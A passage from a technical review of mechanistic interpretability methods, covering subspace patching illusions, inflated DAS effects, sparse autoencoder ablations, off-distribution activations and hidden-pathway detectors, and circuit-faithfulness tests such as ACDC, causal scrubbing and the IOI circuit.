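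Wu and colleagues also criticise the evidence, reading it as a failure to find anything because the MLP direction made the model switch names on only 4.2% of prompts, although the model gets 91.6% of them right. They correctly point out that a logit difference can halve without changing any behaviour, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the average logit difference on IOI is about 3.5, so removing 46.7% of it is a shift of about 1.6. Makelov and colleagues had argued that three components with effects of this size would together flip the answer. The logit difference seems the better guide here because accuracy can miss partial contributions, as it missed three of the four contributing heads in the "Paris" and "Rome" example.

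The criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so training could produce a direction that simply outputs the second fact's answer. Wu and colleagues would train on many facts and test on others.

On IOI, Wu and colleagues measured an interchange accuracy of about 70% for a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% for the MLP neurons, close to the results they were disputing. They then trained a direction on the output of each attention head in that layer, and each one scored 0%. Heads 8.6 and 8.10, the layer's two S-Inhibition Heads, together scored less than 20%, and only a direction across all the heads reached the full score. Wu and colleagues conclude that the signal is distributed across heads. The metric could explain some of this, because it counts only switched answers, so a head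 that moves the logit difference halfway scores 0%.

Geiger, who co-authored both DAS and the reply, also co-authored the published version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). Its abstract attributes the problem to naïve approaches to subspace interventions, which leaves open the possibility that careful ones could avoid it.

For a claim about localization, the case against the MLP direction is stronger than the dispute over terms suggests. Such a claim is about what the intact network depends on, and copying the whole block makes almost no difference, so the block is a poor candidate. The block could in principle contain two real signals that cancel, like the two neurons that add and subtract 2 in the earlier example. But the result with random weights shows that the direction's effect is not evidence of a learned signal.

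### Learned directions with more effect than the whole state

The residual direction that passed the tests removed 140.7% of the logit difference, while copying the whole residual stream, which contains that direction, removed 123.6%. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain how a part can have more effect than the whole, and show that the training objective is largely responsible.

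Let Δ = h′ − h be the change that a patch of the whole state makes, and let w be the gradient of the metric at that place. Under the linear approximation that attribution patching uses,

effect of the whole state = w·Δ

effect of a direction d = (w·d)(d·Δ)

The effects of any set of orthogonal directions that span the space add up to w·Δ, so one direction's effect can exceed the total only if the other effects sum to a negative number.

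For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so the whole state has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w, at 22.5° to Δ, has an effect of 1.207, and the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.207. The first effect exceeds that of the whole state because the patch also moves the state along the second coordinate, which affects the metric although no input changed it. Patching the other direction as well would cancel this movement. If w is (0, 1) instead, the whole state has an effect of 0, but the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 0.5. This is the illusion again, with a disconnected first coordinate and a dormant second one.

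When all the prompts share one direction w, the largest possible effect depends only on the angle θ between w and the average change:

largest effect / effect of the whole state = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

For the 45° angle in the example, this gives a ratio of 1.207. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, θ is about 72° and the ratio is about 2.1. A direction chosen purely for its effect would therefore change the output about twice as much as changing the input does, so it would be neither h₃ nor (1, 1, 0)/√2.

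Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first trained directions at the readout, the final state at the last position, from which the model computes its logits. Copying the whole state there has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input, which they call T. They trained DAS from the same starting points with different objectives:

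- Cross-entropy, a common training loss, keeps rewarding a higher probability for the second prompt's answer. The effect exceeded T in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases in which any direction could exceed it, and the median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T.
- A squared error penalises any departure from T in either direction. The median distance from T was 3.0%.

The model, prompts and method were the same, so the difference comes from the objective. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between w and the average change was 79.7°. At that angle, the formula gives a ratio of about 3.3. Most of the change in the final state between prompts has little to do with the answer, which allows a lot of inflation.

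Earlier in the network, copying one state usually produces only part of T, so Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the effect of copying separately at each place. They compared it with the effect of DAS at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six models of up to 1 billion parameters. DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them, or 90%, typically by 0.14 T.

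In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B has to label a movie review "great" or "terrible". Copying the model's whole state at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 moved the answer by 0.09 T, while intervening on a learned direction in the same state moved it by 0.86 T. Holding later attention patterns fixed reduced the direction's effect to 0.09 T, the same as copying the whole state. The direction had mostly made later heads attend to the verb more strongly, which the real change in the prompt does not do. Across all the places they tested, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the summed excess but only 10% of the summed effect of copying whole states.

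At 4,300 places, DAS had an effect but copying the whole state had no significant positive effect. The median DAS effect at these places was only 0.04 T, but one in ten was above 0.43 T. A map drawn from DAS scores would therefore show the behaviour in places through which the intact model does not appear to transmit it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of copying the whole state, its effects stayed close to that target at all strengths (slope 0.91, intercept 0). Using the average difference between the two kinds of prompt as the direction worked almost as well and required no training on effects.

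The same comparison changes how some published results should be read. CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark of methods for locating linguistic features, ranks DAS first, with a typical score two to three times that of whole-state patching. But on the benchmark's selectivity measure, which subtracts the score on a task with arbitrary labels, DAS beat whole-state patching on the typical task at only two of nine model sizes. Another 2024 study reported a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4B that scored 109.8%, on a scale where whole-state patching scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran its code and got 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85.0 to 137.4%, so the excess over 100% may be due to chance.

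They recommend reporting the effect of copying the whole state next to every learned effect, and not treating the amount by which the learned effect is larger as evidence about the location. They don't claim to settle whether this excess is an illusion, since a larger effect doesn't by itself show that a direction is the wrong one. Their whole-state reference copies the state at one token of a region, together with at most one other region of the same layer, so it would miss a signal that needs three regions. Copying a whole state also measures only a net effect, so two large opposing signals can cancel out.

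### Sparse autoencoder features

DAS needs a hypothesis about what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of directions at once from the activations alone. It approximates each activation as

h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

where b is a constant vector, each d is a learned direction of length 1, each f is a number that says how active the feature is, and e is the reconstruction error, whatever the sum fails to capture. On any one token almost all the f values are zero.

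Ablating feature 1 subtracts f₁d₁, while ablating the direction d₁ removes everything along d₁. The results can differ because feature directions need not be at right angles. Suppose d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and both features have an activity of 1, so h = (1.6, 0.8). Subtracting feature 1 leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is feature 2. Ablating d₁ leaves (0, 0.8), so it also removes part of feature 2. The two interventions agree only if the rest of h (the other active features, the constant and the error) has no component along d₁.

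The measured effect of ablating a feature depends on whether the ablation also removes the reconstruction error e. Some researchers subtract the feature from the original activation, which keeps e. Others replace the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction minus the feature, which also removes e. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the intact model, 3.0 when the full reconstruction replaces the activation, and 2.5 when the reconstruction also lacks the feature. Compared with the intact model, the feature appears to contribute 1.5, but 1.0 of that comes from losing e and only 0.5 from removing the feature.

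If a large share of a behaviour depends on the reconstruction error e, no set of features can account for that share. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that the effects of a sparse dictionary's parts need not add up to the effect of the whole state, and the error is one reason. A study that reports only the top features leaves out the error, which can make the behaviour look concentrated in a few features.

The number of features that count as important depends on the autoencoder's dictionary size, which is its total number of features. A small dictionary might have one feature for months, which adds 2.0 to some logit difference. A larger one might have a separate feature for each month. On a prompt about March, ablating the March feature would still lower the logit difference by 2.0. Over prompts that cover all twelve months equally, ablating any one month's feature would lower it by about 0.17 on average.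 The network is the same, but the behaviour depends on one feature under the small dictionary and on twelve under the larger one.

Autoencoders of the same size can also learn different dictionaries because training starts from random values. Suppose French and dates often occur together. One autoencoder might learn a feature for French and another for dates. A second might learn "French without a date", "a date without French" and "French with a date", so that at most one of these features is active on any text, instead of up to two. Ablating "French" in the first autoencoder affects every French text, whereas ablating "French without a date" in the second doesn't affect French texts that contain dates.

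In the study of induction in Gemma-2-2B, ablating the top 50 features did nearly twice as much damage with one training seed as with another. The damage was still well above that from ablating random features, so the broad finding is better supported than the size of the effect or the identity of any one feature.

Autoencoders have an advantage over DAS because they learn to reconstruct activations, so their training doesn't reward a direction for changing the output. In the toy network every activation has the form (x, 0, x), and an autoencoder trained on positive inputs would learn the direction (1, 0, 1)/√2. Patching that feature's value from input 5 into the run on input 1 gives (5, 0, 5), the same activation that input 5 produces. The advantage shrinks if a researcher searches thousands of features for those with the largest effect and reports their scores on the same prompts, because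 the search then selects for large effects, as DAS training does.

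## Activations the network never produces on its own

An activation is off-distribution if ordinary inputs do not produce it. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, patching along the wrong direction raised a unit to 2, though it is 0 on every input. A combination of activations can be off-distribution even when each one is ordinary. Resampling a head gives it an output that it produces on some text, but perhaps no single text produces that output together with the current outputs of the other heads. Such conflicts are one source of the spoofing that Li and Janson describe.

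Whether the network produces an activation on its own depends on which texts count as ordinary inputs. An activation that never occurs on IOI prompts may be common in French novels.

### A worked example

Suppose a network computes two quantities, a and b, that are equal on every ordinary input and range from 0 to 1. Its output is

a + 5 · max(0, a − b)

On ordinary inputs a − b is 0, so the output is a. The table compares this network with a second one whose output is always a because it doesn't use a − b.

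| Start (a, b) | Patch | Result (a, b) | Output | Output if nothing reads a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Set a to 1 | (1, 0) | 6 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | Set b to 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | Set a to 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | Set b to 0 | (1, 0) | 6 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | Set both to 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The patch produces an output of 6, which no ordinary input gives, by switching on a term that is otherwise inactive. In the second network, the state (1, 0) is just as abnormal, but the patch is harmless because the output matches that of an ordinary input with a = 1.

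The silent term also distorts localization. Starting from (1, 1), setting a to 0 changes the first network's output by 1, while setting b to 0 changes it by 5. Noising would therefore rank b well above a, even though the intact network's output always equals a.

An output of 6 would at least make a researcher suspicious. Satchel Grant and colleagues, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example in which a patch produces exactly the expected answer for the wrong reason. A layer outputs

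y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and h₁ always equals h₂, so the two cancel. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1 and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the second into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1, which is the second input's output. A researcher would conclude that h₂ carries the answer, but h₃ and h₄ do. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.

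This layer is linear, so the interaction term that Vaidyanathan and colleagues define is zero for the patch, and noising and denoising agree. Checking for interactions would not reveal the problem.

### Why swapping coordinates leaves the normal range

Grant and colleagues prove that states like (1, 0) are unavoidable for most shapes of activation data. Suppose the ordinary activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, the activations (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on the edge of the disc. Patching the first neuron's value from (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

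The general result is that a set of activations stays closed under every possible swap only if it contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. One half of the proof is immediate, since a swap only creates such combinations. For the other half:

1. Choose any combination of values, each of which its coordinate takes somewhere in the set.
2. For each coordinate, find an activation in the set that has the chosen value there.
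3. Start from the first of these activations and patch in the remaining values one at a time. Each result stays in the set, because the set is closed under swaps.
4. The last result is the chosen combination, so the set contains it.

Boxes with sides parallel to the axes are the only convex shapes in which the range of each neuron does not depend on the values of the others. The line a = b is the opposite extreme, since knowing a fixes b.

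The theorem guarantees that at least one swap leaves the set of activations, but it does not give the fraction that do. About 9% of random swaps leave the set if activations are spread evenly over the disc, and almost all do if activations lie only on its edge.

### Measuring distance from normal

Mahalanobis distance compares one activation x with the average μ and covariance Σ of a sample of ordinary activations:

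D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The Mahalanobis distance D measures how far a point is from the mean, in units of the usual spread in each direction. Suppose two neurons both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but D is 1.0 for the first and 4.5 for the second, because the neurons rarely move in opposite directions.

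The mean always has D = 0, so mean ablation would count as perfectly normal by Mahalanobis distance, even for the component whose outputs lie on a circle and never at its centre. Two other measures handle curved shapes better. Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from x to the closest ordinary activation. The local PCA residual is the distance from x to a flat surface fitted through nearby ordinary activations.

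Nadaf (2026) describes *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library flags a patched activation when its Mahalanobis distance D from the mean of ordinary activations exceeds 2. Over ordinary activations, D² averages to the number of dimensions, whatever their distribution. Nadaf's models have 4,096 dimensions, so an ordinary activation typically has D near 64, and the check would flag almost everything unless the library rescales the distance.

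Earth mover's distance compares two sets of activations rather than scoring a single activation. For sets of equal size, it pairs each point in one set with a point in the other so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. If the ordinary states are (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the patched states are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the distance is 1, even though each coordinate has the same average and spread in both sets. The distance does not show which patches are responsible for the difference.

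Grant and colleagues used it to compare ordinary and intervened activations in the residual stream for three methods:

- Mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two conditions, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct
- Reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, in layer 25 of the same model
- Boundless DAS, in a 7-billion-parameter model

In each case the distance was larger than the baseline distance between ordinary activations. The autoencoder produced unusual activations even with no feature ablated. Mean-difference patching and DAS also produced them, even though both changed the model's behaviour as intended. Grant and colleagues stress that these results show only that divergence occurs, not that the methods' conclusions are wrong.

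### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Moving an activation along a disconnected direction changes nothing downstream, even if the result is far from any activation the network produces on its own. Divergence can also be harmless when later layers use only part of the information in a quantity. For example, if they depend only on the sign of b, patching b from 1 to 3 has no effect, even if b = 3 never occurs alongside the current value of a.

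Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on what the researcher is claiming. A change that doesn't affect the final output can still alter an intermediate layer, so it could invalidate a claim about that layer. Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it undermines the researcher's claim.

The first is a hidden pathway, a unit or direction that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output after an intervention. In their example, four numbers feed three units:

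- u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if their sum is positive and "B" otherwise. Inputs of class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), with sums of 0.25 and 0.5. Inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), both with a sum of 0. The third unit is silent for all four.

The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which makes u₃ = 0.5 and leaves the other units at 0. The answer changes to "A" as intended, but only through u₃, which the network never uses for class A. Adding the same difference to (0, 0, 1, 1) also produces the answer "A", but through u₁, which class A inputs do use.

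Grant and colleagues support their reading by moving the patched activation to the nearest point between the two class A activations, which removes the effect. This is weak support because the nearest point is the class A average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which has a sum of 0, so the network would answer "B" for it.

The second way is a dormant change, in which an intervention looks right in one context and fails in another. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, "C", whose score is u₃ + c − 1, where c comes from the context. "A" scores u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃ and "B" always scores 0.25. After the patch that sets u₃ to 0.5, the network answers "A" when c is below 0.75 and "C" when c is above 0.75. Without the patch, "C" would need c above 1.25. Tests that used only contexts with a small c would miss this change. Ruling out such changes would mean testing every context, so Grant and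 colleagues recommend testing several and reporting any divergence that later layers can read.

They also propose an algorithm for distinguishing the two kinds of divergence. It finds the part of a patched activation that deviates from nearby ordinary activations, adds that part to other ordinary activations, and classifies the divergence as harmless if the output barely changes. When ordinary activations lie on the line a = b, that part of the patched state (1, 0) is (0.5, −0.5). Adding it changes the output by 5.5 in the network with the silent term. It still changes the output by 0.5 in the network that outputs only a, where the patch is harmless, so the classification depends on how large an output change is tolerated.

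The check in *reward-lens* uses a simpler rule. It calls a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the two answers' rewards, and harmless otherwise. This rule can't distinguish a hidden pathway from an important component, since both have large effects.

### Planting hidden pathways to test the detectors

In a real network, nobody knows which patches succeed for the right reason. To get around this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. The models chose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

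Each planted unit computes max(0, u·x − t), where x is the input to a later MLP block, u is a chosen direction, and the threshold t is slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore exactly 0 on all those prompts, and the models' answers don't change. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time, in four families:

- Silent: new units that write directly towards an answer or a random token
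- Hijacking: units that drive one existing neuron
- Distributed: units that drive 64 existing neurons
- In-range: units that drive 128 existing neurons, each held within its natural range, so that only the combination is unusual

They then ran about 1.4 million interventions on the residual stream, including full patches, mean differences at various strengths and several versions of DAS. They repeated each intervention with the planted units switched off, and counted it as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the desired answer only with the units on.

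Their own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), tests the layers after the patched activation rather than the activation itself. It reruns the intervention while holding each later MLP neuron within the range it covers on ordinary prompts with the same answer. The score is the resulting drop in logit difference, divided by a typical logit difference on ordinary prompts. If clamping lowers the patched model's logit difference from 4 to 1 and a typical value is 3, the score is 1. A variant first moves each later layer's activations onto a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest activations from ordinary prompts.

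The table gives the range of AUROC values across the four models and two tasks, counting only successful interventions. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Silent, hijacking and distributed | In-range |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local PCA residual | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
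| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' algorithm | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| HPC, clamping each neuron | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC with local projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The first two distances were often worse than guessing, because wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to ordinary activations than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change in activations can alter the answer through a planted pathway, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger change. Replacing the factor 5 with 500 in the worked example would have a similar effect, since a gap of 0.01 between a and b would then add 5 to the output.

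HPC's high scores on the first three families are limited evidence for the method, because clamping a silent unit to its natural range of 0 switches it off, which is nearly how Liu and Chen defined the right answer. They treat these families as sanity checks. The in-range family is the real test, and no detector passed it consistently. On the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, no detector was reliably better than guessing.

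### How often it happens in unmodified models

Searching for a direction makes hidden pathways more likely to matter. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task with planted silent, hijacking or distributed pathways, the planted units supplied most of the logit difference in 81 to 100% of its successes. On subject–verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but 47 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen also barred DAS from the direction it had found in the unmodified model and from the 32 directions in which the activations vary most. DAS still succeeded on 8 to 26% of the pronoun examples, mostly through planted pathways.

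These pathways are artificial, so the figures are weak evidence of how common natural ones are. Liu and Chen also ran HPC on the unmodified models, counting a success as suspicious if its score was above 1. Among full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% were suspicious for any model and task. When DAS was barred from its best direction and the single most variable one, Pythia-6.9B had no suspicious cases among 2,232 successes, but Qwen2.5-7B had 49 among 154 on the agreement task. Liu and Chen call these 49 cases candidates because later layers may compensate for the clamping and inflate the score.

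This is reassuring for whole-activation patches on simple tasks, within limits. When Liu and Chen applied the same cut-off to models with planted pathways, it caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes in the first three families but at most 2.6% in the in-range family. HPC also leaves out attention heads and earlier token positions. The detector scores are somewhat unstable. Rerunning one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware changed some scores by up to 0.21, and the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66.

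### Keeping interventions near normal activations

One way to avoid these problems is to penalise unusual activations while searching for a direction. Grant and colleagues add a counterfactual latent loss to the DAS objective. If a patch should leave the network with u as the value of one variable and w as the value of another, they average the ordinary activations on inputs that really have u and w, and call the average h*. For a patched activation ĥ, the extra loss is

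½ · |ĥ − h*|² − ½ · cos(ĥ, h*)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this loss reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange accuracy.

They also tried a version of the loss that applies only to the directions DAS identifies as causal, on a small classifier with ten classes and artificial activations. Training on this loss alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007 along the causal directions, compared with 0.032 for the usual DAS loss, and accuracy was above 99% for both. The directions also transferred better to groups of classes not used in training. Across 30 training runs, a smaller distance in training correlated with higher accuracy on the new classes (R² = 0.73).

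The loss needs ordinary inputs with the right combination of values, and its target is an average, which may not resemble any real activation. Grant and colleagues note that the loss doesn't distinguish pernicious divergence from other divergence, and that reducing distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways without ruling them out.

Liu and Chen penalised unusual activity in later layers instead. On the pronoun task in GPT-2 small, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that depended on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When DAS could not use the genuine direction, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but at least 92% of the remaining successes still depended on the planted pathways.

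Another approach is to repair an activation after the intervention. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a diffusion model on a billion residual stream activations, teaching it to turn random noise into realistic activations by removing the noise in steps. To repair an activation, they mix it half and half with noise, and the diffusion model then denoises the mixture in 20 steps. This should restore normal structure while keeping most of the content.

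They tested this by applying it to ordinary activations in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and putting the results back into the model. The model's loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. When they pushed activations along sparse autoencoder features to steer the model's text, the repair made the text more fluent at the same strength of the intended concept.

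Luo and colleagues tested the repair on steering, and using it for ablation would raise new difficulties. The diffusion model might restore some of the information the researcher removed, which would make the ablated part look unimportant. It also handles one token at a time, so it would miss combinations of activations that are unusual only across tokens or layers.

A mean-difference intervention moves activations in a straight line, but ordinary activations may lie on a curve. In an example from *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model's predictions for the next number follow a bell curve with a mean of 300 or 700 and a standard deviation of 100. Moving straight from one average activation towards the other until the mean reaches 500 makes the predicted distribution too wide, while following the curve of activations for intermediate means keeps the standard deviation close to 100. *Manifold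 Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) similarly finds that moving along the curve keeps outputs closer to those the model produces without intervention than moving in a straight line does.

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the curve from data and scores a path by summing how far the model's outputs along it stray from its natural ones. Such a score depends only on outputs, so a patch that produced a natural answer through a hidden pathway would still score well.

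Staying close to normal activations rules out some of the experiments that localization needs. If a and b are equal on every ordinary input, a network that outputs a behaves the same on those inputs as one that outputs b. The two networks also match under any intervention that keeps a and b equal. Only a patch that makes a and b differ, producing a state such as (1, 0), can show which one the network uses.

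## Testing a whole circuit

Most of the experiments so far change only one part of a network or a small group of parts. Proposing a circuit means claiming that some components and connections produce a behaviour and that the rest of the network isn't needed for it. To test this, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check how closely the output matches the intact model's. They call this match faithfulness. For the IOI circuit, the test replaces the outputs of most heads in GPT-2 small at once, so the choice of replacement can matter far more than it does for a single head.

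### Nodes, edges and paths

Suppose components A, B and C run in that order, so that C reads the sum of the embedding, A's output and B's output. Researchers can ablate A at three levels of detail:

- Node ablation replaces A's output everywhere. B, C and the final logits all receive the replacement.
- Edge ablation replaces A's output for one receiver only. Ablating the edge from A to C changes C's input from embedding + A + B to embedding + A′ + B, while B and the logits still receive the real A.
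- Path ablation replaces A's contribution along one complete route, such as A to B to C to the logits. The researcher has to run B twice, once on A′ to supply C and once on A to supply the logits.

GPT-2 small has a total of 156 heads and MLP blocks, about 11,600 edges and about 10¹⁷ paths. A path has 26 options in each of the 12 layers, because it can go through one of 12 heads or skip them all, then go through the MLP block or skip it. Miller and colleagues left path ablation out of their experiments because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth.

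A circuit is minimal if every part of it is needed. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out that a circuit that isn't minimal under node ablation can be minimal under edge ablation. For example, a head whose effects through two edges cancel looks unnecessary under node ablation, like the MLP block with two opposing neurons, but ablating either edge alone changes the output.

### Finding a circuit with ACDC

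ACDC, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for a circuit by testing edges one at a time:

1. Start with every edge in the model, a set of clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ.
2. Begin at the output and work back towards the input.
3. Replace the activation that an edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt, and measure how much the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions rises.
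4. If the rise is below τ, leave the edge ablated for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.
5. The edges that remain are the circuit.

The threshold τ largely determines the circuit's size. In experiments on Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that raising or lowering τ by a factor of 2.5 changed the circuit's size by a factor of about two to three.

The circuit ACDC finds also depends on the order of testing, because each test starts from a network that ACDC has already pruned. In the model that returns max(h1, h2), either head is enough, so ACDC removes whichever one it tests first and then has to keep the other. Both possible circuits reproduce the model perfectly, but neither shows that the other head would also be enough.

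### Causal scrubbing

ACDC identifies which edges matter but not what they do. *Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) also tests a hypothesis about what each component computes. The hypothesis consists of a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph of the proposed explanation, and a mapping from the explanation's nodes to the model's nodes.

Suppose a model reads three numbers and should answer "true" if the first or the second is above 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two checks, and C plays no part. The test replaces activations in every way that the hypothesis implies is harmless:

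1. Pick a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7). D should represent "true".
2. Draw another input for which D should also represent "true", say (8, 0, 4).
3. Work backwards to D's inputs. The first number of (8, 0, 4) is above 3, so give A a random input whose first number is also above 3, such as (9, 1, 1). The second number is not above 3, so give B an input such as (2, 3, 5).
4. Fill everything that the hypothesis calls irrelevant from random inputs. C might run on (1, 7, 6), and the second and third numbers that reach A might come from (4, 8, 2).
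5. Run D on this mixture and record the output. Repeat for many reference inputs, and compare the average performance with the intact model's.

If the hypothesis is right, D still outputs "true" when it receives "true" from A and "false" from B. If C matters, its random values will lower the average.

Redwood Research acknowledges that the test can't rule out every wrong hypothesis. It checks only whether activations that a hypothesis treats as equivalent are interchangeable. The hypothesis that A checks whether the first number is 3 or less would also pass, because it sorts the inputs into the same two groups as the correct description.

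Scrubbing is stricter than the usual circuit test because it resamples activations inside the circuit as well as outside it. It also treats each path separately, so it takes a lot of compute in deep models.

### How the IOI circuit's score moves

To measure how much the choices in their catalogue matter, Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit, whose published score of 87% is

recovered = 100 × (average logit difference of the circuit) / (average logit difference of the model)

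Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating heads. The test therefore left intact some connections that aren't in the circuit, such as those from the Previous Token Heads to the Name Movers.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Rises to nearly 150% |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Falls (significantly for nodes, not for edges) |
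| Ablate at all token positions, not just those outside the circuit's specified positions | Falls |
| Average over more prompts to get the mean activations | Rises |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Rises substantially |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than with the other order |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A score of 150% means the isolated circuit prefers the right name much more strongly than the model does, so it is a worse match than 87%. This is a problem for the published circuit, because ablating edges at specific positions is the test that most closely matches the hypothesis.

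The term "mean ablation" doesn't specify how many prompts are averaged, and that number can affect the result. Miller and colleagues needed only about four prompts per average to reproduce the 87%. They suspect that an average over so few prompts still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers (spoofing, in Li and Janson's terms), while an average over more prompts only removes the information.

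The order of averaging matters because prompts differ in how strongly the model prefers the right name. Suppose the model's logit difference is 1 on one prompt and 5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on both. The model and the circuit both average 3, so the published formula gives 100%, even though the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 300% and 60%, which average to 180%.

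Scores on real prompts vary in the same way. Under a fixed method, the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Scores can easily become extreme when the model is nearly undecided. If its logit difference is 0.02 and the circuit's is 3, the score is 15,000%. Near-undecided prompts explain the outliers but not the wide middle range. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have a low spread as well as a good average, because errors on different prompts may cancel in the average.

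They found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. One lets Pythia-2.8B recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. This circuit recalled sports far better when everything outside it was set to its mean than when it was resampled. Resampling reduced accuracy to 0%, below the 33% expected from guessing, because the resampled activations come from an athlete in a different sport and push the model towards that sport. The researchers who proposed this circuit wanted to find where recall happens, not to reproduce the whole behaviour, so the 0% doesn't refute them.

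### When the ablation decides which circuit is correct

A score that depends on the method would be less worrying if researchers could check it against a true circuit. Miller and colleagues tried such a comparison using Tracr, which compiles a program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so researchers know exactly how the model works.

One of their programs, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of letters so far that are "x". Given "y x z x w", it returns 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4. The compiled model uses one MLP block and one attention head. The head reads from the MLP block and also directly from the input, but it uses only the position of each letter from the input.

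Whether the edge from the input to the head belongs to the true circuit depends on the ablation. Consider position 4, where the letter is "x", and a second prompt, "z w w y x", where it is "y":

| Ablation of the edge | What the head receives at position 4 | Effect | In the circuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Letter x, position 4 | – | – |
| Resample | Letter y, position 4 | None, since the head ignores the letter | No |
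| Zero | Nothing | The head loses the position | Yes |

The model is the same in each row, and researchers know its program completely. They can still disagree about the circuit if they disagree about whether working out positions is part of the task.

This explains why none of the three discovery algorithms tested in the original ACDC study fully recovered the correct circuits for X-Proportion and a program that reverses a sequence. The algorithms were ACDC; Subnetwork Probing, which learns by gradient descent what to ablate; and Head Importance Scoring, which ranks heads by a gradient estimate. All three used or approximated resampling, but Conmy and colleagues defined the correct circuits by zero ablation. Subnetwork Probing and Head Importance Scoring also scored nodes, although the correct circuits consisted of edges.

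Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit as the edges the model needs under resampling and adapted the two node-based methods to score edges. All three algorithms then separated the circuit's edges perfectly from the rest on both programs. ACDC already worked with edges, so its improvement came entirely from the new definition.

### Whether one ablation is best

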